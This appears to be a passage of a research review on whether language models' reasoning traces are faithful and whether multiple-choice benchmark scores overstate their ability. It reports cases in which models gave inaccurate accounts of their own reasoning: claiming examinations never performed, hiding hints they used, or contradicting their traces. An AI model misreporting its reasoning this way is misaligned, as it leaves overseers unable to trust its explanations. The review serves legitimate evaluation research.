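Traces can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. One answer in each pair should be "yes" and the other "no", but models sometimes gave the same answer to both and changed their arguments to fit. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 percent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did it on 0.04 percent. A bias towards "yes" or "no" is much like position bias, and the models did not mention it.

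The same researchers looked for what they call *unfaithful illogical shortcuts* in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. A model takes such a shortcut when it uses clearly invalid reasoning to reach a correct answer and presents that reasoning as sound. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, sometimes found models guessing openly.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with

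> 2*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + 3*b*<sup>*n*</sup> = 4*c*<sup>*n*</sup>.

The only answer is *n* = 1, and proving it requires an argument, based on divisibility by 2 and 3, that no larger *n* works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tried *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 for *n* = 2 and found that no whole number *c* fitted. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, though the trace contains no such examination.

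To find more cases, Arcuschin and colleagues used 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the models' correct solutions. A language model picked out the steps that each solution depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. The researchers then read the flagged solutions. They found shortcuts in models from all three developers they tested. Shortcuts were less common in reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same developer.

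Memorisation could explain some of this, since a model that has memorised the result has only to produce a plausible route to it. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the pattern also appeared on the 2024 Putnam exam, held after the models' training data ended. Lack of ability is a less likely explanation for the strongest models, which labelled the same steps clearly illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation.

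Arcuschin and colleagues argue that something other than the reasoning in such a trace must have produced the answer, because that reasoning depends on a step the model itself can identify as invalid. This is plausible but not certain. A model can make an invalid step while solving a problem and detect the error only when asked to check, in which case the trace would accurately record bad reasoning. Even then, the trace's claim of a careful examination would be unsupported, and a coder who accepted it would record a proof where the model had tested one example.

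### Traces can be informative without being complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that traces can still be useful even if they omit a great deal. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. The problems had whole-number answers and were not multiple-choice, because a model could guess a multiple-choice answer correctly without using the clue.

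Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. METR measured how well a model could decipher each clue without writing out its reasoning. Models often failed to mention the easy clues. But of the 21,272 traces with clues that the model could decipher only by writing out its reasoning, just three plausibly showed neither the steps for deciphering the clue nor an admission of using it.

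METR also showed o3, an OpenAI model, each problem and trace without the clue, and asked it whether the solution had come from a clue. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the solutions that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on easy clues, so it may be possible to tell from a trace that a model used a clue even when the model doesn't disclose it.

These results are most reassuring about strategies that take several written steps. A model that tests four values in a profit formula, as GPT-4o did with the economics question, usually has to write down the calculations. Picking the "messiest" number takes no calculation, so a model could easily do it without leaving a record.

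Models that saw only the answer options did nearly as well when they answered immediately as when they reasoned first, so most success without the question also seems to need little writing. METR's near-perfect result for difficult clues doesn't cover those cases. Detection was also easier in METR's study than it is in exam traces, because a correct answer with no derivation is suspicious when the problem is beyond the model. A model that correctly answers a grade-school science question may have known the science or spotted a cue.

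Other researchers doubt that the words in a trace mean much. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports several of their findings. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable reasoning. In another study, 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, so a coder who labels one of those steps records a strategy that made little difference.

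Quanta Magazine also quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who dismisses some of the sceptical research as out of date. He says that a well-known failure reported by Apple came from a training quirk that is absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. His reply concerns whether models can reason and leaves open whether their traces report how they do it. The researchers interviewed agreed that negative results about reasoning ability, especially in small open models, may not hold for the latest commercial ones. The same caution seems sensible for findings about traces.

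### What a coded frequency can support

A stated strategy is some evidence that the model used it, and the absence of a strategy from the trace is weaker evidence that the model did not. A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a count. Let *u* be the share of answers in which a model used a shallow cue, and *d* the share of those in which the trace mentions it. Let *f* be the share of the remaining traces that mention the cue although it had no effect. The share of traces in which a perfect coder would find the cue is

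> *m* = *ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

Suppose coders find a shallow cue in 10 percent of traces and models never mention cues they did not use, so *f* is 0. If models disclose 90 percent of the cues they use, roughly the best rate in Young's study, the true frequency of cue use is about 11 percent. If they disclose 25 percent, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with planted hints, the true frequency is 40 percent.

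When a model rarely discloses its use of shallow cues, a trace that mentions no cue is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose a model uses a shallow cue on 30 percent of items and discloses it in a quarter of those cases. If a trace discloses no cue, the probability that the model used one falls only from 30 to 24 percent. With 90 percent disclosure, it would fall to 4 percent.

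Mentions that had no effect, by contrast, inflate the count. If *f* is 10 percent, a model that never used the cue would produce the same count of 10 percent. Planted-hint studies estimate *d* for hints, but not *f*. The value of *f* is unlikely to be zero, at least when models can see the question, because many such mentions only check a finished solution.

In the choices-only traces, undercounting is probably the bigger problem. The low count of shallow cues fairly describes what the models wrote, but these cues take fewer words than knowledge-based strategies and are easier to leave out, so their true share could be considerably larger.

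### What a causal test would need

To find out whether a cue caused an answer, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. Balepur and colleagues did this for one item by replacing the car engine with a gas stove. A proper test would need many items and several runs of each, because a model's answers vary from run to run. It would also need control edits that change the wording just as much but leave the cue in place, since any rewording might alter the answer.

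Changing the item shows whether the cue matters but not whether the written reasoning played a part. Zaman and Srivastava separate the two with *causal mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that does not. Let *x* be the original question and *c* the trace that the model writes for it. Let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the question with a hint and *c*<sub>h</sub> the trace written for that version. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

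> direct effect = *p*(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
>
> indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it has the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises this to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Removing the hint but using the trace written with it gives 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the trace.

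In the experiments with a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. Something a trace does not mention can therefore still influence the answer through that trace. With metadata hints, however, the indirect effect for the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B was negative, so its traces made the hinted answer less likely.

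The same design would work for exam cues, with *x*<sub>h</sub> as an item that contains the cue and *x* as the same item without it. It would not identify which sentence in the trace mattered. To test that, researchers could delete the remark about 375, let the model continue from that point, and compare the result with deleting a different remark of similar length. They would need to see and edit the full trace, which in practice means using open-weight models.

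When deleting part of a trace doesn't change the answer, the result can be hard to interpret. With the full train question, a model might divide 150 by 2.5 and also reject the absurd speeds, and either would be enough to reach 60 km/h. Removing only one would leave the answer the same, so researchers would also have to remove both.

The sentence may also report a real cause of the answer without having affected the answer itself. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found cases in which QwQ-32B acknowledged a planted cue but had strongly favoured the suggested answer before it wrote anything. Deleting the acknowledgement would probably have changed little, although the cue had changed the answer. For a benchmark score, editing the items is therefore a more important test than editing the trace. It also works on commercial models because it requires only their answers.

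## How much the answer options add to a score

The most direct way to measure how much the options add to a score is to ask a model the same questions without them. In the *free-text version* of the train question, the model reads that a train covers 150 kilometres in 2.5 hours and has to produce the answer, 60 km/h, itself. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown compared multiple-choice and free-text versions of 15 benchmarks across 27 models in *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, first posted in July 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

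Some of these benchmarks, such as MMLU, were originally multiple-choice, so the researchers removed the options. Others were originally free-text, such as GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For most of these, the researchers used existing multiple-choice versions, whose wrong options are incorrect answers that 60 open models had given.

They asked the questions in five ways:

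| Format | What the model sees before it reasons | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Options first | Stem and options | Picks an option |
| Free text | Stem only | Writes its own answer |
| Options last | Stem only | Sees the options afterwards and picks one |
| Options first, with substitution | Stem and options, one of them replaced by "No other option is correct" | Picks an option |
| Options last, with substitution | Stem only | Sees the altered options afterwards and picks one |

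When the options came last, ordinary models had to name a letter immediately. Reasoning models wrote a second trace before answering, so the options could still influence which letter they chose, but not their first solution.

### Separating exploitation from lucky guesses

A model will usually score higher with options, if only because it can guess. The study's *exploitation score*, *E*, removes the marks that guessing would explain. Let *A*<sub>MC</sub> be the model's accuracy with options, *A*<sub>FT</sub> its free-text accuracy, and *k* the number of options. Suppose that the model gets every item right that it can solve in free text and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy with options is then

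> *A*<sub>FT</sub> + (1 − *A*<sub>FT</sub>)/*k*.

The exploitation score is the actual accuracy minus this figure, which simplifies to

> *E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub>(*k* − 1)/*k*.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 percent of four-option questions correctly with the options and 60 percent without them. Guessing on the remaining 40 percent would add 10 points, bringing the score to 70 percent. *E* is the 20-point difference between that and the model's actual score of 90 percent.

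The maximum of *E* is (1 − *A*<sub>FT</sub>)(*k* − 1)/*k*, which a model reaches if it answers every question correctly when given the options. This maximum is 30 points in this example, but only 3.75 points for a model that answers 95 percent of questions correctly in free text. A small *E* may therefore mean only that the model had little left to gain.

"Exploitation" is also a harsher word than the formula justifies. Someone who can't recall a drug's name but recognises it in a list does know some pharmacology, yet *E* counts that mark the same as one gained by picking the "messiest" number. *E* is the net of all such gains and any marks lost when a distractor leads a model away from an answer it would otherwise have found.

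Some of the gain may come from the options alone, as in the choices-only test, and some from using the options and stem together, as when a model tries each value in a profit formula. The study has a second measure to separate these. One way to do so is to assume that the model does as well on items it can't solve as it does in a choices-only test, instead of guessing blindly. If its choices-only accuracy is 40 percent, the expected score in the example rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76 percent. Six of the 20 points could then come from the options alone, and the other 14 would need the stem too. Six may be an overestimate, because items that are hard to solve may also be hard to guess.

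### Which models gain most

In the first version of the paper, which reports on 25 models, those with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. These raw differences include guessing, so a model that rose from 60 to 85 percent gained 25 points but would have an *E* of 15. Even after the researchers allowed for guessing, most of the leading open reasoning models gained more than any ordinary model did.

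Small models often did worse with options than without, because difficult distractors misled them. The three researchers therefore warn against reading a small model's low multiple-choice score as a lack of ability. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) reports a related problem in models tested on Italian proverbs. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 mentioned all the options throughout their traces and settled on one only in the last lines, and their answers sometimes contradicted the traces.

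It is less clear why reasoning models gain more. They may benefit from long traces, which give them room to test each option. Training may also matter, because reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions can reward guessing and simple elimination, as Guo, Ge and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones can't settle this, because the two groups also differ in size, developer and training data.

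The options may help harmlessly by correcting small slips, when a model picks the option nearest its own answer. This explained about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model answered correctly only with the options. It explained far more in some ordinary models, including 59 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 86 percent for Gemma 3 12B, both from Google. For those two, the options mostly corrected answers that were nearly right, at least on numerical questions.

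Whether models reasoned before or after seeing the options made a large difference. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text ability when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. To check whether seeing the options early caused the higher scores, the researchers scored the options-last format generously, counting a question as correct if the model got it right either in free text or when it picked an option afterwards. Even so, the three largest ordinary models scored higher when they saw the options first. For Qwen3 models, the gap was wider when the researchers turned off reasoning for the final choice.

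The other reasoning models did better under this generous scoring than when they saw the options first, as expected, since they had two attempts and could reason again after seeing the options. The study therefore can't cleanly separate these models' ability to solve a problem from their use of its options.

In the options-last format, a model can solve a problem and still pick the wrong letter. This happened in about 4 percent of cases for DeepSeek R1 70B, but in 67.5 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. A capable model should not fail so often to match its own answer to a list, so part of the Qwen figure may reflect a problem with the prompt or with how the program read the reply. The generous scoring was meant to keep such failures from looking like exploitation.

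### Evidence from newer models

Studies of newer models use other designs, and two of them found the opposite. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice accuracy with free-text accuracy, using whichever of three graders gave the highest free-text score. Averaged across regions, the gap was 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini, one of the weakest models. The gap also varied by language and reached 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic.

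These gaps include points gained by guessing, which helps weak models more. With four options, blind guessing would add 5 points for a model with 80 percent free-text accuracy and 12.5 points for one with 50 percent. Guessing would therefore produce some of the difference between the gaps for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini even if neither model used the options in any other way.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made elimination harder by pooling the options of several questions into one list. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell by 3 points and that of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell by 24. However, the models had their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and the correct answer was still on the list for them to recognise. A strong model could score just as well with pooled options and still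 do much worse when answering in free text. The two studies don't refute the claim that reasoning models gain more from options, but they count against a simple rule that better models gain more.

### More and harder distractors

Absurd distractors do not seem to be the main problem. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a revision that drops questions most models find easy and raises the number of options from four to ten. According to its ICML summary, the paper concluded that harder wrong options do not reliably remove the advantage models get from seeing the options.

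That conclusion fits what is known about elimination. A model that rules out seven of ten options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly from the rest, compared with one in four for a blind guess among four options. If a model can test options by putting them into a formula, adding six more mostly gives it more options to test.

The comparison needs care, though, because *E* depends on the number of options. A model that scores 90 percent with options and 60 percent without has an *E* of 20 points if there are four options. With ten, solving and guessing together explain only 64 percent, and *E* is 26 points. The same two scores therefore suggest more exploitation on MMLU-Pro just because lucky guesses are rarer there. MMLU-Pro's questions are also harder, so there are more that models can't solve without options, and where the options could help. The cleanest test would be to ask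 the same questions with four options and then with ten, and to report the accuracies as well as *E*.

How distractors are written may matter more than how many there are. In the choices-only test, most models beat chance on exams that were multiple-choice from the start. Below-chance scores usually came from exams that were originally free-text and had distractors added later. Many of those distractors were real mistakes by other models, which may be the options a model is most likely to pick when it can't see the question.

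### What a wrong choice reveals

Teachers often use distractors to diagnose mistakes. A pupil who chooses 375 km/h in the train question has probably multiplied 150 by 2.5 instead of dividing. According to the ICML summary, this inference is unreliable for models, because the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it actually made.

For example, a model might misread the time as 5 hours and answer 30 km/h in free text. In the multiple-choice version, 30 is not an option, so the model has to choose something else. If it picks 6 km/h, a teacher would suspect a misplaced decimal point, although the model actually misread the time. Many different errors are therefore recorded as one of three wrong answers that the item writer chose in advance.

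Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, nevertheless found useful information in wrong choices. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. It predicted held-out answers more accurately when it used the specific wrong option chosen than when it used only whether the answer was right. Its estimates of the language models' ability had a rank correlation of 0.920 with a public leaderboard based on human preferences.

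The two findings are compatible. Weak models may tend to choose 6 km/h and stronger ones 375. Distractors could then help rank models by their general level, even if they don't show what went wrong in a particular calculation.

### Replacing the key with "none of the above"

A *none-of-the-above substitution* replaces one option with a statement that no other option is correct. If it replaces the correct answer, a model can no longer score by recognising that answer. A model that has solved the problem should choose the new option, because its own answer is not listed.

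In the choices-only test, reasoning models beat chance by 12.63 points with ordinary options and by 5.29 points after the substitution. The drop suggests that the substitution removes many of the cues the models use, but it could also come from how often they chose the new option. They picked it about 56 percent of the time, although it was correct on only a quarter of the items. If they did so without regard to the other options, they would be right 25 percent of the time when they picked it. In the other 44 percent of cases, the correct answer would still be among the other options three times out of four, with one fewer distractor.

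A model that picks the key 37.63 percent of the time among four options, and spreads its errors evenly, would pick it 47.5 percent of the time among the remaining three. Its accuracy after the substitution would then be

> 0.56 × 0.25 + 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.475 ≈ 0.297,

or 4.7 points above chance, close to the observed 5.29. So the cues may work as well as before whenever the key is present, and the lower score may mostly reflect the models' fondness for the new option when they can't see the question.

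With the question visible, most models lost 10 to 20 points when the substitution was made in the options-last format, and smaller models lost more. The researchers took this to suggest that larger models can exploit the options even when the correct answer is absent. Larger models may instead lose less because they solve more of the problems and so more easily notice that the correct answer is missing.

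### Medical questions without their correct answers

The best-known experiment of this kind is in medicine, where models score at near-human levels on multiple-choice exams. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, call a single accuracy score on such exams a poor proxy for competence. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. They then asked six models to reason step by step through both versions.

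| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after substitution (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, and that the drops suggest pattern matching.

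The article's text gives the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in a different order from its table, but the table agrees with the counts of correct answers. The researchers also seem to have calculated the confidence intervals on 74 questions instead of 68, since the limits for all six models are multiples of 1/74. DeepSeek-R1's interval, for example, runs from 2.70 to 18.92 points, which is 2/74 to 14/74. That would not change the overall picture, because the largest drops are far too big to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1's drop is a net loss of only six questions.

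A more serious weakness is that "None of the other answers" was correct on every altered question. A model would have scored 100 percent by always choosing it and zero by never choosing it, regardless of what the model knew about medicine. The experiment therefore mixes failures of medical reasoning with reluctance to choose that option. Including altered questions where the option was wrong would have helped to separate the two. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* includes such questions, so always choosing the option earns only a chance score there.

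This reluctance could be reasonable. Medical exams usually ask for the best available answer, and a doctor asked for the best next step may reasonably choose the second-best treatment when the best is not listed. The clinician who checked the 100 altered questions rejected 32 of them, so the substitution often failed to produce a clear question. Examiners may also rarely make "none of the above" the correct answer, in which case a model would learn from its training data to avoid it.

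The substitution does not block elimination entirely, because a model that correctly rejects every remaining treatment will arrive at "None of the other answers" without having worked out the right one. It lowers the scores of models that rely on recognising a familiar answer or settle for the option that looks least bad.

### "None of the above" on newer models

All six models in the medical study are now old. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted at the time that the study did not include GPT-5-Thinking or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

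Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tried a related test on ten models, most of them newer. Each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, then answered its own version. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.40. GPT-5 scored 0.79, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The samples were small, but the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

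This shows that newer models can still fail on such questions and that a later version may do worse than an earlier one, but the failures may not come from a lack of subject knowledge. Each model wrote its own test, so it could leave a defensible answer among the options and then sensibly choose it. A low score could mean that the model rewrote the questions badly or that it couldn't answer them.

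Eltahir and colleagues avoided both this problem and the one in the medical study. On QuALITY, they removed the correct answer from two of every five questions and included "none of these" as an option in every question. They could then count two kinds of error: choosing a wrong option when the correct answer was missing, and choosing "none of these" when it was present. The table gives the results for four of the 11 models.

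| Model | Chose an option when none was correct (%) | Chose "none of these" when an option was correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.3 | 14.6 |

The weaker models tended to avoid "none of these", as the medical study suggests they would, but the two Gemini models chose it too often. A test in which it is always correct would therefore overstate the Gemini models' ability. These results come from reading comprehension with little or no written reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would handle a medical case with reasoning switched on.

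### Other explanations for the gap

Models can score higher on multiple-choice questions than on free-text ones without using test-taking strategies, because the options sometimes make a vague question clear. For example, the question might be "What do plants need to grow?", with "sunlight" as the expected answer. A model that answers "water" in free text is factually correct but gets no mark. If the other options are "darkness", "sugar" and "salt", the same model will choose "sunlight" and get the mark.

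The researchers used two filters to exclude questions that depend on their options. They dropped stems with phrases such as "which of the following", and stems that did not end in a full stop or question mark. The question about plants would pass both filters. Vagueness is a much weaker explanation for benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, whose questions were written to stand alone.

The filters also limit what the results cover. They reduced MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130, and kept about 63 percent of a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes ARC. Some questions that passed still had no answer a program could check. One asked whether a state court should look to federal or state law, and each option gave a reason as well as a verdict. The free-text comparison therefore applies mainly to questions with short answers, such as numbers and formulas. Options may help more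 or less on questions that ask for an explanation. Nobody can calculate *E* for a question that makes no sense without its options.

Strict grading could also widen the gap. The study's program rounds the stored answer to as many decimal places as the model gives, then requires an exact match. If the stored answer is 0.33 and the model writes 0.3333, the program marks it wrong. The researchers meant this to penalize excess precision, but a model that saw 0.33 among the options would choose it and get the mark.

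Grading errors can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an apparent effect of 29.8 points that disappeared once the researchers corrected a fault in the scoring. They also withdrew a finding that fine-tuning had lowered commonsense accuracy by 3.0 points. When they asked the models the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

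We can calculate how many correct answers the grading program would have to reject to explain a given gap. In the earlier example, the model scored 90 percent with options and 60 percent without, for an *E* of 20 points. If the program wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct free-text answers, the true free-text accuracy would be 66.7 percent and *E* would fall to 15 points. For *E* to be zero, the true accuracy would have to be 86.7 percent, so the program would have to have rejected almost a third of all correct answers. Errors on that scale are possible in a badly designed test, but someone who read a few dozen rejected answers would notice them.

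The options-last format gives better evidence on this point, because the model ends by choosing a letter and a strict grader can't reject a correct one. The three largest ordinary models still did better when they saw the options before reasoning. GPT-4o also did better this way on the microeconomics questions, by about 6 points. Those questions are numerical and complete without their options, so vague wording and strict grading are unlikely causes. But the 6-point difference is much smaller than the raw gaps of 20 to 30 points between multiple-choice and free-text scores. Those gaps also include the effect of lucky guesses, and may include the effect of answers that the program wrongly rejected.

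## Ways to repair or replace multiple-choice tests

Answer options can raise a model's score through blind guessing, elimination, shallow cues and working backwards from the options. A change that blocks one of these may not block the others. If test developers delete the items that one model can answer without seeing the question, the remaining items still contain clues that stronger models can use. Harder distractors don't reliably help either. Developers can also rewrite items, change the scoring, require explanations, mix the options of several questions, or remove the options.

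### Rewriting flawed items

The most direct way to block a shallow cue is to edit the question that contains it. Guides to writing exam questions already have a rule that the options should be alike in content, which prevents odd ones out. The exothermic-reaction question broke this rule by listing a car engine among kitchen objects. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer picked the right answer from the choices alone.

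This is a single case, and the repair is incomplete. The model now treated the glass bottle as the odd one out, so the edit had moved the cue from the correct option to a wrong one. A more uniform set might be a gas stove, an electric kettle, a microwave oven and a refrigerator. Only the stove burns fuel, and noticing that takes some of the chemistry in the question. Editing items this way is slow, because someone has to read the traces, rewrite the options and check that only one is correct. It also misses any cue that the model used but that doesn't appear in the traces.

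TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice version, some wrong options were paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by choosing the option that differed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes the developers' new version, which gives every question one correct and one incorrect option, so neither can be the odd one out.

That removed one cue but left others. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone. It scored 83 percent on the new TruthfulQA, where chance is 50 percent. It scored 93 percent on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and 87 percent on HellaSwag itself.

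These figures show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use all of it. The trained model had learned from many items how each benchmark's correct answers tend to differ from its wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10 percent, Qwen3-4B scored 41 percent with this training and 23 percent without it.

### Auditing a whole benchmark

*BenchMarker* uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw in each item:

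- **Contamination:** the tool searches the web for the question and its answer, and a model judges whether the item itself appears in the results. A page that merely states the relevant fact does not count.
- **Shortcuts:** three strong models try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool flags the item if they find the key but their guess doesn't match the real question.
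- **Writing errors:** models check the item against 19 rules from education research, one at a time. The rules require, for example, a single correct option, plausible distractors and grammar that fits the stem.

The shortcut check is stricter than a plain choices-only test. On TruthfulQA, it reduced the share of suspicious items from 83 to 6 percent, because the models had usually guessed the right question. Some of those guesses may have come from memory, since the tool found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's items online. The check can also mistake knowledge for a shortcut. For example, a model that rejects an option because spiders don't eat grass is using biology, but the tool records a shortcut if the model then guesses the wrong question.

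The researchers validated the tool against 8,042 human judgements, about half of them existing labels for writing errors in student exams. GPT-5 was the best model at detecting shortcuts, and its labels matched human labels on 82 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.61. However, people judged only whether the guessed question matched the original, so their labels don't confirm that the models used a shallow cue. For writing errors, the best single model had a kappa of 0.53 on AI benchmarks, but no general-purpose model exceeded 0.33 on the student exams. For contamination, the best combination of model and search engine reached 0.44. The tool is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for rejecting a particular item.

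An audit of up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks found flaws in every benchmark. Education researchers call an item unacceptable if it breaks at least two writing rules. Every HellaSwag item in the audit did, and in seven of the benchmarks more than 90 percent of items did. SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, had shortcuts in 21 or 23 percent of its items (the paper gives both figures). Items from student exams had fewer writing errors, but more of them were online, often as flashcards or on tutoring sites.

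Shortcuts seemed to matter less than bad writing. Ten models averaged 77 percent both on items with shortcuts and on items without them, and removing the items with shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by two places, a bigger change than removing random items usually caused. Shortcuts could still have raised scores despite the equal averages, because the items that had them might have been harder without them.

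The tool also found new faults in repaired benchmarks. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by a language model, and the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7 percent in MMLU to 17 percent. The share with more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 percent. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but the added distractor "does not change" is also correct. Such an item lowers scores only because models must choose between two right answers.

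*BenchMarker* and the trained classifier give different results on shortcuts in MMLU-Pro. *BenchMarker* flagged 12 percent of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, while the classifier beat chance by 14 points on MMLU and by 31 on MMLU-Pro. A likely reason is that the distractors added in MMLU-Pro have a recognisable style. A classifier can learn that style from many examples, but *BenchMarker*'s models see one item at a time and may miss it.

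Automatic rewriting doesn't yet solve the problem. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to fix TruthfulQA items, using a list of the items' writing errors. The share with two or more errors fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error. The audit is also fairly expensive, mainly because it runs 19 separate checks for writing errors on each item.

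### Changing the scoring

Ordinary scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a test-taker should always guess. Educators have devised rules that make guessing less attractive or give credit for partial knowledge. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tries several of them on language models. For a question with *n* options, three of the rules are:

- **Negative marking:** a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1/(*n* − 1), and declining to answer earns 0.
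- **Elimination scoring:** the test-taker lists the options it thinks are wrong and earns 1/(*n* − 1) for each distractor on the list, but nothing at all if the list includes the key.
- **Elimination with a penalty:** each distractor on the list earns 1/(*n* − 1), and listing the key costs 1 point.

The table shows the expected score on the train question for a test-taker who makes the best use of each rule.

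| What the test-taker knows | Ordinary scoring | Negative marking | Elimination scoring | Elimination with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 and 600 km/h are wrong | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 60 km/h is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Negative marking cancels the average gain from a blind guess, but a test-taker who has ruled out two of the four options still gains by guessing. That guess is right half the time, so it earns ½ × 1 − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ of a mark on average. The earlier model could solve 40 of 100 questions and discard two distractors on each of the rest. Negative marking lowers its average score from 70 to 60, and 20 of those 60 marks still come from elimination.

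Elimination scoring openly rewards ruling out options, and it distinguishes a test-taker who has rejected two options from one who knows the answer. Without a penalty, however, it rewards blind guessing more than ordinary scoring does. On a four-option question, crossing out two options at random leaves the correct answer in place half the time and then earns ⅔, for an average of ⅓, compared with ¼ under ordinary scoring.

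The researchers tried these rules on 31 models, using ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. On ARC, the ranking of models under negative marking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ordinary ranking. Rewording the ordinary instructions gave a correlation of 0.93, so negative marking changed the ranking no more than a new prompt did. Both elimination rules gave 0.80, which suggests that they measure something else as well.

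Part of that difference may come from how well models follow unusual instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5 percent on ARC with ordinary scoring and 14.2 percent with elimination scoring. The researchers attribute the drop to reluctance to reject options, but the model scored 42.1 percent when the elimination rule included a penalty. Removing the penalty can't lower the score for the same set of rejected options, so the model must have responded differently to two similar prompts. It also scored zero when asked for a probability for each option, which looks more like a formatting failure than ignorance of science.

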